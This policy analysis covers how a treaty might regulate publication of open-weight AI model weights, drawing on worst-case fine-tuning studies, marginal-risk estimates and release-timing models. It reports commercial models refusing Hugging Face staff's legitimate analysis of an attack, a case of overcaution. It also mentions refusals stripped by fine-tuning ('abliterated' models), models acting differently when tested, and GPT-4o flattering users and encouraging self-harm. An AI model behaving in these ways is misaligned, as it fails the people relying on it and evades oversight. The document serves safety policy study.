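A company with a hosted model can respond to such doubt by adding safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the protections that Anthropic promises once a model reaches its chemical and biological thresholds: classifiers that screen requests and answers, access controls, and security for the weights. None of these would constrain someone running a downloaded copy. Under a release cap, then, the technical body can respond to a doubtful result only by allowing or forbidding publication. The capability clause proposed earlier bases that decision on how the model's scores compare with its level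 C. This is more predictable than a company's judgement, but it relies heavily on the tests.

### Testing what others could make of the weights

It is reasonable to test a hosted model as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that if the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should instead assess what a well-resourced user could get out of the model through fine-tuning. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so at least one developer that such a rule would bind has endorsed the principle.

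Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user. Ordinary users run the model as it is, perhaps with a published trick for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have data, money and expertise comparable to the original developer's. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how to make it themselves. A test that assumes an unskilled attacker would miss this risk.

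They also argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. More kinds of attacker can reach it, and its developer has no control over them. Anterola and colleagues put a similar idea into their formula. They multiply the harm expected from a model available through a public API by an exposure factor, s, which is 1 for the public API itself, less than 1 for access restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights:

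H(open) = s × H(API)

If the parties will accept added harm of at most L, a model's weights may be published only if its expected harm through an API would be below L/s. With s = 4, for example, the limit on expected harm through an API would be a quarter as high for open-weight models as for hosted ones.

Nobody knows the real value of s, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their exposure factors are assumptions. Their estimates of harm are also rough. They calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm through a public API. That figure scales with their estimate of current cybercrime, which is $500 billion but could range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It also leaves out the help that defenders would get from the same model. At the bottom of the cybercrime range, the added harm would still be about $14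 billion, so their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm doesn't depend on the exact starting figure.

Drafters who want a lower line for open weights risk counting the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues apply their discount to the capability of a model as released. If testers have already fine-tuned the model to elicit its most dangerous capabilities, their results include part of the danger the discount is meant to cover. The remaining reasons for a lower line are the wider range of attackers and the lack of monitoring. But the largest open-weight models need hardware that many would-be attackers can't afford, and defenders can adapt open weights to their own systems, which weakens the case for a lower line. A somewhat lower line still seems justified, but negotiators won't find a number for it in the literature.

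### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt to test open weights in this way is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate, before the release, how dangerous an adversary could make the model. They fine-tuned versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to train a model of this quality from scratch.

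Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that rarely refuses, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards.

Fine-tuning greatly changed the biology results. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. Testing only the published version would not have measured what the model knew. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On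 outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model.

The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but would not advance them much.

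Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity, and all versions performed level with or below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which the original training was already meant to correct.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, although Wallace and colleagues stress that it also drew on other evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. OpenAI's own tests had also found that the default model stayed below the indicative thresholds for High.

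One of the study's outside reviewers was METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The weakest point was the threshold for rating a model High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

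The biology results were close to the expert baselines. According to METR, o3 had already exceeded experts on three of four biology tests, so a "below High" rating seemed to depend largely on the test of laboratory procedures. An outsider can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly comparable to o3, but not that o3 was below the High threshold. A treaty body would have to publish the threshold, or at least show it to all parties.

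METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was wise. OpenAI's assumptions about an adversary's budget were another limit. METR gives the example that they would not cover a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text to OpenAI, which asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft.

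Despite these gaps, the study shows that a developer can test for the worst case before release, and that the results can differ greatly from those of testing the default model. The study is less useful as evidence about today's models. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level.

### Whether treaty parties could agree on a measured floor

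Rival states are unlikely to accept a line whose meaning depends on one company's private judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, or floor, that any company may exceed with stricter rules of its own. For cyberattacks, they would base it on the 32-step simulated network attack. A model crosses the lowest floor if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. They collected these results:

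| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0 of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had only a tenth of the token budget. The table shows why a shared floor might help. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's model did better on this test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing under it. The proposed floor would have triggered extra safeguards for both models.

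A line between no successes and some successes is easier to defend in a negotiation than a line at, say, 5%, since nobody has to explain why the figure isn't 4% or 6%. Parties still need to agree on the number of runs. Anterola and colleagues try to reduce the role of luck by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they use, one success is enough to meet this requirement, so a single run can still decide the result. A model with a 1% success rate would meet it about 10% of the time in ten runs and 63% of the time in a hundred. Parties could avoid this by fixing the number of runs, or by requiring the lower end to be above a small positive figure such as 1%, which two successes in ten would satisfy and one would not.

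The fixed token budget also needs regular review. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens may succeed with more, and attackers can afford more tokens as computing gets cheaper.

Anterola and colleagues designed the floor to trigger safeguards and closer scrutiny, and say it should not be the only basis for deciding releases. A treaty that used it as level C would go further than they recommend. The treaty would also have to require testers to fine-tune the model first, and the results in the table do not reflect that step. All six models are closed, so negotiators cannot tell from the table which open-weight models a cap at this level would bar.

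For biology, Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible floor. The evidence is too limited to connect test scores with the chance that an attack succeeds, and the most dangerous stages lack agreed tests. The companies word their lower thresholds similarly, but this helps only a little because Anthropic finds its own version hard to apply. Negotiators could still choose a provisional threshold, such as expert performance on a named set of tests. They would have to admit that it was a political choice and expect some parties to call it too strict and others too lax.

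A cyber floor looks achievable, at least as a measuring procedure. Anterola and colleagues call their proposal "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no existing body can compel the necessary audits and punish violations across companies. A treaty would also have to settle who runs the tests. States may hesitate to share their best elicitation methods, since the same methods would help them use AI in their own attacks.

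### The case for a tested line, and its costs

The main reason to prefer a capability cap is that it concerns the harm people want to prevent. Distilled models and specialised biological models are subject to the same test as any other, however little compute their developers used. The cap also does not need to be lowered as algorithms improve, because the test will still detect dangerous abilities achieved with less compute.

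A capability cap can also permit models that a compute cap would needlessly block. A compute cap at 10^24 FLOP would have barred the release of gpt-oss-120b, although OpenAI's tests suggested that publishing it would add little danger. If those tests were sound, the compute cap would have blocked a useful model for a small gain in safety. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that if nobody tests models before release, people may discover that one has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

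These advantages depend on tests that find the dangerous capabilities a model has. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's best training methods but still list several ways they may have fallen short, including limited training data, simple tools, and no attempt to restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Tse and colleagues add that models may behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. Testers also have only weeks, while people who download the weights can keep improving the model for years, with tools that didn't exist when it passed.

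A test can also become too easy to be useful. The best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as a basis for their floor. A pass mark on such a test may bar nearly every strong model, dangerous or not. Harder tests bring disputes over which version to use. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, but that version includes only some of the 1,507 tasks. The top result on the full set was about 20%. A treaty that named the benchmark but not the version would allow either figure to be used.

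Parties will have reasons to exploit these uncertainties. A state whose firms rely on open release can point to the lack of evidence of real-world harm, while a state that fears attacks can point to methods the testers did not try. Test scores may also be harder to reproduce than compute totals, which should come out similar for any engineers working from the same records. Two teams testing the same model may get different scores unless the treaty fixes the tools, the budget and the amount of fine-tuning in advance.

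Worst-case testing is also expensive, although running the model costs little. Ten attempts at the network attack with 100 million tokens each would take roughly 7×10^19 FLOP for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Fine-tuning the model as a rich adversary would, and paying experts to write questions and set baselines, costs far more. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and MIRI estimates that an entire training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million. LLM-jp-4 8B used about half that much compute, so its developers could face a test that cost more than the final training run.

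## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with the tools available to them. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if the people who would misuse it can get the same help elsewhere. To estimate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version with open-weight models that people could already download, and the small difference contributed to its decision to publish. Both of the model clauses proposed earlier would bar a model over the cap regardless of its marginal risk, even if ten others like it were already public.

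### From the threat to the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. An analyst takes one kind of misuse and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use a model.
2. Estimate the existing risk, without open-weight models.
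3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Following the steps in order helps prevent a common mistake. An open-weight model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little if the same information is on Wikipedia. A researcher who starts at the fourth step may overlook this and conclude from the model's accuracy that its developer should never have published it.

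Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers already had free tools for finding software flaws, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open-weight models. Photoshop had long made sexual images of real people possible, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise could then run the result on a laptop. Victims had already come forward, and good defences were hard to find.

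The cyber judgement dates from early 2024 and rests on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An analyst would have to redo it for 2026 models.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They noted that the incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient to show that open-weight models increase the risk. The studies are also insufficient to show that the models don't increase it.

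They also acknowledge that the procedure can't settle a release decision by itself. It gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing, and it misses dangers that nobody has thought of. An analyst also has to choose a baseline, which could be the world as it is or the same model offered through an API. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while its gpt-oss study used the open-weight models of mid-2025. A model could add a lot of risk relative to the 2021 baseline and almost none relative to the 2025 one, so a treaty that relied on marginal risk would have to name its baseline.

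### A trial at the laboratory bench

In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for an attack. They also suspected that information might not be the main obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with the practical work.

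They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of objectives but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

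The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of that group completed the step. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

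So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence on whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, after the fact, and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small reduction in success is possible and a very large increase is unlikely.

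How much a factor of 1.4 matters depends on what the person is trying to do. In the formula H = N × P × h from the previous section, a 40% increase in P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, raises the expected harm by 40%, which is a lot if the attempt could start a pandemic. But we can't take the figure for P from the trial, because it left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks.

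The result is also only limited evidence about open-weight release. A closed model without safety classifiers is a reasonable stand-in for a frontier model whose weights are public, but the participants did not fine-tune their models or build software around them, as a determined group could. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They also compared language models with the internet alone, whereas a treaty body deciding on a new release would need to know what that release adds to the open-weight models people already have. Nobody seems to have run a trial that measures this.

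### How far open models trail closed ones

Cyber capabilities are easier to test, and the results show how fast the baseline changes. The simplest way to summarize this is by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the best model available was not significantly better than that day's leading open-weight model. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the earlier frontier model. The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on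 private benchmarks than on public ones and closed developers sometimes do not release their best models.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in cyber skills alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, an attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

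When the most capable models have just improved sharply, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026, so the gap has probably not narrowed further.

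These results imply that releasing another model like GLM-5.2 would add little to what attackers can already download, but releasing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add a great deal, at least until a comparable open-weight model appeared.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar ones. Delaying a release is therefore valuable, provided it slows attackers more than defenders.

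### Who would get the capability anyway

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of that condition. Suppose a developer withholds a model. Some people who want its capabilities will find a substitute, perhaps by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a foreign release. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). If the developer had published the model instead, the group would have had it from the start. Publishing therefore adds, on average:

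q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how much the capability helps the group. The more easily a group finds substitutes, the less a release adds.

Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, is 0.95, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. The rate for defenders, many of whom are small organisations that can't steal weights or buy access on a grey market, is 0.70, which gives an average wait of about 1.43 years. Opportunists, who would misuse a free download but wouldn't look for anything else, have a rate near zero. The table shows what a release adds after one year, both at these rates and with the rates for adversaries and defenders halved.

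| Group | Rate per year | Added after one year | Added with rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39q | 0.62q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50q | 0.70q |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0 | about q | about q |

At the original rates, withholding the model takes more capability from defenders than from the adversaries it is meant to stop. Advocates of open release can use this result, but it does not prove that release is better, and Commey does not claim it does.

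One reason is that the order depends on the rates, which are assumptions. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82q for adversaries and 0.22q for defenders. Another is that a unit of capability may help attackers do more harm than it helps defenders prevent. With the figures in the table, and counting only defenders and sophisticated adversaries, release reduces harm if the harm defenders prevent per unit of capability is at least 0.78 times the harm adversaries cause per unit. Including opportunists, who gain the most from a release, raises this threshold. If they do a fifth as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, it rises to 1.18. These estimates leave out any harm that results from being unable to withdraw the weights later.

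The model also simplifies how groups get a capability. In the model, they search independently, at constant rates, and have either an adequate substitute or nothing. In the basic version, everyone can use weights as soon as they are published. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights and be unable to run them.

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller model that includes opportunists, the benefits of open access and irreversible losses. With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give the model to selected defenders for 1.72 years and then publish it. Immediate open release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control and then release with minimal restrictions. Over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open release with safeguards is best in 43.6% of cases and permanent control in 18.3%.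 These shares are not probabilities, and the share for permanent control rises to 32.3% when Commey widens the range of assumptions and falls to 7.7% when he narrows it.

These results depend heavily on safeguards, which Commey assumes deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though experts can remove them. That figure may be too high, because opportunists can download models that someone else has already altered to stop refusing requests. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated", a term for such models, finds more than 8,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

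### How a treaty changes the baseline

In Commey's model, the rate λ at which a group obtains a substitute is the sum of the rates for its separate routes to one. A treaty could slow several of these routes at once. A training cap would slow independent development, a release cap would end lawful open releases above it, and limits on distillation would partly close that route. Theft and releases from states outside the treaty would remain.

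If the treaty halved both rates, a release would add 0.62q for adversaries after one year instead of 0.39q, and 0.70q for defenders instead of 0.50q. The proportional change for adversaries grows over time. After three years without a treaty, a release would add only 0.06q for them, since nearly all of them would have found a substitute by then. With the rates halved, it would add 0.24q, four times as much.

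Publishing the same model therefore matters more under a working treaty than without one. Release also adds more for defenders, so the calculation does not show that the cap should be stricter. But adversaries' gain rises by a larger proportion, because their other routes to the capability are faster and they lose more when the treaty slows those routes. Adversaries can therefore go from gaining less than defenders to gaining more. In Commey's illustrative values, the capability helps adversaries slightly more than defenders, with q at 1.10 and 0.95. At the original rates, a release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. With the rates halved, it adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.67 for defenders. The difference is tiny, and the rates are invented, but the reversal means that a finding that release favours defenders may no longer hold once a treaty based on it takes effect.

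Negotiators also can't assume that today's lag between open and closed models would persist under the treaty. A developer who wants to publish a frontier model now can argue that a similar one will be available for download in four to seven months anyway. If every capable state enforced a release cap, nobody could lawfully release that similar model. Even now the lag is a poor estimate of λ, as Commey points out, because the time between two releases differs from the time a particular group needs to obtain a substitute and put it to use.

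He recommends that anyone reviewing a release treat national policy as one of the things that determine λ, and reopen the review when controls or available models change. That suggests a treaty should set an expiry date on any finding that a release adds little risk. A leak, or a release by a state outside the treaty, raises λ and makes further releases look less harmful, so a party that wants its firms to publish might not work very hard to prevent leaks.

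### Small steps and a growing total

A test of marginal risk can also let total risk grow through a series of small increases, even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a treaty permits any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10% compared with what is already public. If developers publish eight models in two years, each at the limit and each compared with the one before, expected harm rises to 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times its starting level. Every developer has followed the rule, but the parties have accepted a doubling that they might have rejected in a single release.

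OpenAI's release of gpt-oss was one such step, as it was expected to increase biological capability slightly. The next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

Measurement error makes this ratchet harder to stop. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would usually miss a doubling of the odds of success, so it is very unlikely to detect an increase of 20%. Four successive increases of that size would more than double the odds.

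Advocates of open release can fairly answer that the total need not grow like this. Defences also improve, partly because defenders use the new models, and a negligible risk may still be negligible after several increases. Kapoor and colleagues include defenders' responses in their procedure for this reason. Commey nonetheless accepts that a release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors and still raise the total capability available for harm.

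One way to stop the ratchet is to keep the baseline fixed, as OpenAI does by comparing with the tools of 2021. The treaty body then measures each model's added risk from the same starting point, however many models developers have published since. Another is to put an absolute ceiling beside the relative test:

> No Party shall permit publication of a model's weights unless the technical body finds that publication would add no more than L to expected harm and that the model scores below level C on every listed dangerous-capability evaluation.

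While public models are well below the ceiling C, the relative test would mainly catch sudden jumps. As public models improved in small steps and approached C, the ceiling would become the main limit. A cap that only follows the best public open-weight model would never stop this gradual improvement.

The ceiling becomes hard to defend if a model above level C gets out anyway. Commey considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding another model does not reduce that adversary's capability, and it deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding is still worthwhile if it prevents enough misuse by others, such as opportunists who don't have the leaked model or can't run it. If copies are widely available and easy to use, that reason mostly disappears. The parties would then do better to have a procedure for raising C than to let each state decide that the ceiling no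 longer applies.

### The companies' letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, AI companies began arguing in public about what open-weight releases add. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 had alarmed the American industry by coming close to frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, responded with a letter dated 24 July urging policymakers not to restrict open weights, and many more signed later.

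In the letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and because many outside researchers can find and fix problems that a single company would miss. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the danger. The companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept action against unlawful copying of closed models.

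An attack on Hugging Face that same month gives some support to the point about defenders. The company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the material looked like an attack, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This shows that a defender may need a model it controls, but not that the public needs one. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted model for emergencies without anyone publishing its weights.

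Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. In his reply on 27 July, he denies that Anthropic has ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and describes those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He also thinks that barring American firms from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

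He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. In terms of Commey's model, he is claiming that attackers turn capability into harm more effectively than defenders turn it into protection. The Hugging Face attack is not evidence about whether this is true in biology, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests only that the models of mid-2025 had not yet given novices the ability to make such a weapon.

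Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who run open ones. But OpenAI and Google also signed, and they sell closed models too, so commercial interest does not explain every signature.

Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He does not specify in his reply what should happen to a model that fails, so his proposal is a duty to test, not yet a capability cap. The letter's phrase about demonstrated harms could rule out such a cap if it means waiting until someone has been hurt.

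Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Both would slow some ways of developing substitutes, which would increase what each new release adds. He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need the Chinese government's agreement. He also thinks China might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons because they threaten it too.

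## What changes because a release cannot be undone

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer cannot take published weights back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If someone had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old one would have stayed on people's computers.

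### What a developer loses, and what remains

Publication ends four kinds of control.

| Control | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The company can switch the model off for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Monitoring | The company can look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see how people use their copies |
| Withdrawal of access | The company can block a customer | Anyone with a copy can use it and pass it on |
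| Enforced updates | The company can replace the model for all users at once | Each user decides whether to install a fix |

Developers' inability to force updates to open-weight models also matters when nobody intends harm. Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in a popular open-weight model spreads to all the products built on it, and the companies or people who make those products may never install the fix.

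Some weaker controls remain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, removing a model's files from hosting sites can slow its spread but cannot reverse the release, and a safer replacement can make the harmful model obsolete sooner. However, Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and anyone with a copy can upload it somewhere else.

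Removal probably works better for very large models. Few people own the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most users must rent access from a company that runs it. If those companies stop offering the model, most users lose access, but a well-funded group with its own hardware can keep running it.

A licence that forbids harmful uses may influence a business that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that modified versions re-uploaded to hosting sites don't reliably keep the original's restrictions. They also describe liability as unsettled when someone modifies a model and causes harm with it. Clear liability could make developers more careful before release, but a court would first have to trace the harm to a particular model. Developers can mark the weights to make tracing easier, though a determined user can remove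 the marks. Regulators may also have the legal power to order a recall, as they do in the EU, but they can't enforce the recall against people they can't identify.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be better. Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit of 1 unit a year for five years, but there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and causes a loss of 100 units. Publishing it now has an expected value of 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 units.

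The developer could instead spend six months on a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Waiting gives up half a year of benefit, so a published model brings 4.5 units. The test blocks publication 1.6% of the time, and a dangerous model gets through 0.4% of the time. The value of waiting is:

0.984 × 4.5 − 0.004 × 100 ≈ 4.03

Waiting is better by about 1 unit. More generally, it is better if:

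p × c × (L − R) > d

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models the test catches, L is the loss, R is the benefit that remains after the wait, and d is the benefit lost by waiting. R appears because blocking a dangerous model also gives up its benefits. In the example, the left side is about 1.5 and the right side is 0.5.

The next table changes one number at a time to find the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

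| Quantity | In the example | Waiting loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | below about 0.65% |
| Share of dangerous models caught | 80% | below about 26% |
| Loss from a dangerous model | 100 | below about 36 |
| Yearly benefit | 1 | above about 2.8 |
| Length of the test | 6 months | above about 18 months |
| Share of safe models blocked by mistake | 0% | above about 23% |

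The loss is so high because nobody can recall the weights. If the company hosted the model and could switch it off soon after the harm began, the loss might be only 10. Releasing now would then be worth 4.8 and waiting about 4.4, so the company should release the model and watch it closely.

The loss that matters in the formula is the loss that waiting can prevent. If there is a 70% chance that another developer will soon publish equally dangerous weights anyway, the preventable loss falls from 100 to 30, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Commey makes the same point with his substitution rates. A treaty that binds all capable developers brings the preventable loss back towards 100.

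In this example, the developer should publish once the model passes the first test rather than keep testing. A model that passes has only about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. A second six-month test, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce the benefit by another 0.5 units and be worth only about 0.3.

Someone who thinks a release could help start a pandemic will reject these numbers. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, publishing would be a bad bet even after the model passed, because a 0.4% chance of that loss outweighs the benefit many times over. Defenders of open release can answer that this reasoning would forbid almost anything if the imagined loss were large enough. The two sides then disagree about how likely and how large the worst outcomes are, and a better test would help only if it could make the remaining chance of such a loss extremely small.

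### Who pays for the delay

Particular groups bear the half unit of lost benefit. Tse and colleagues list users who must keep sensitive data on their own premises, people in places without reliable internet, and speakers of languages that the large companies neglect. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1's release let researchers independently study a nearly state-of-the-art model.

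Delaying the release of an open-weight model can hamper defenders. After hosted models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves, to finish analysing the July 2026 attack. If a rule had delayed its release past that month, they would have had to look for another model during an emergency.

Delay can also postpone the discovery of faults. OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's behaviour after the update went out, and a private test by a small team might miss the same kind of problem. This favours giving many people hosted access before the company releases the weights, so that they can find faults while it can still correct them.

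### Staged and defender-first release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

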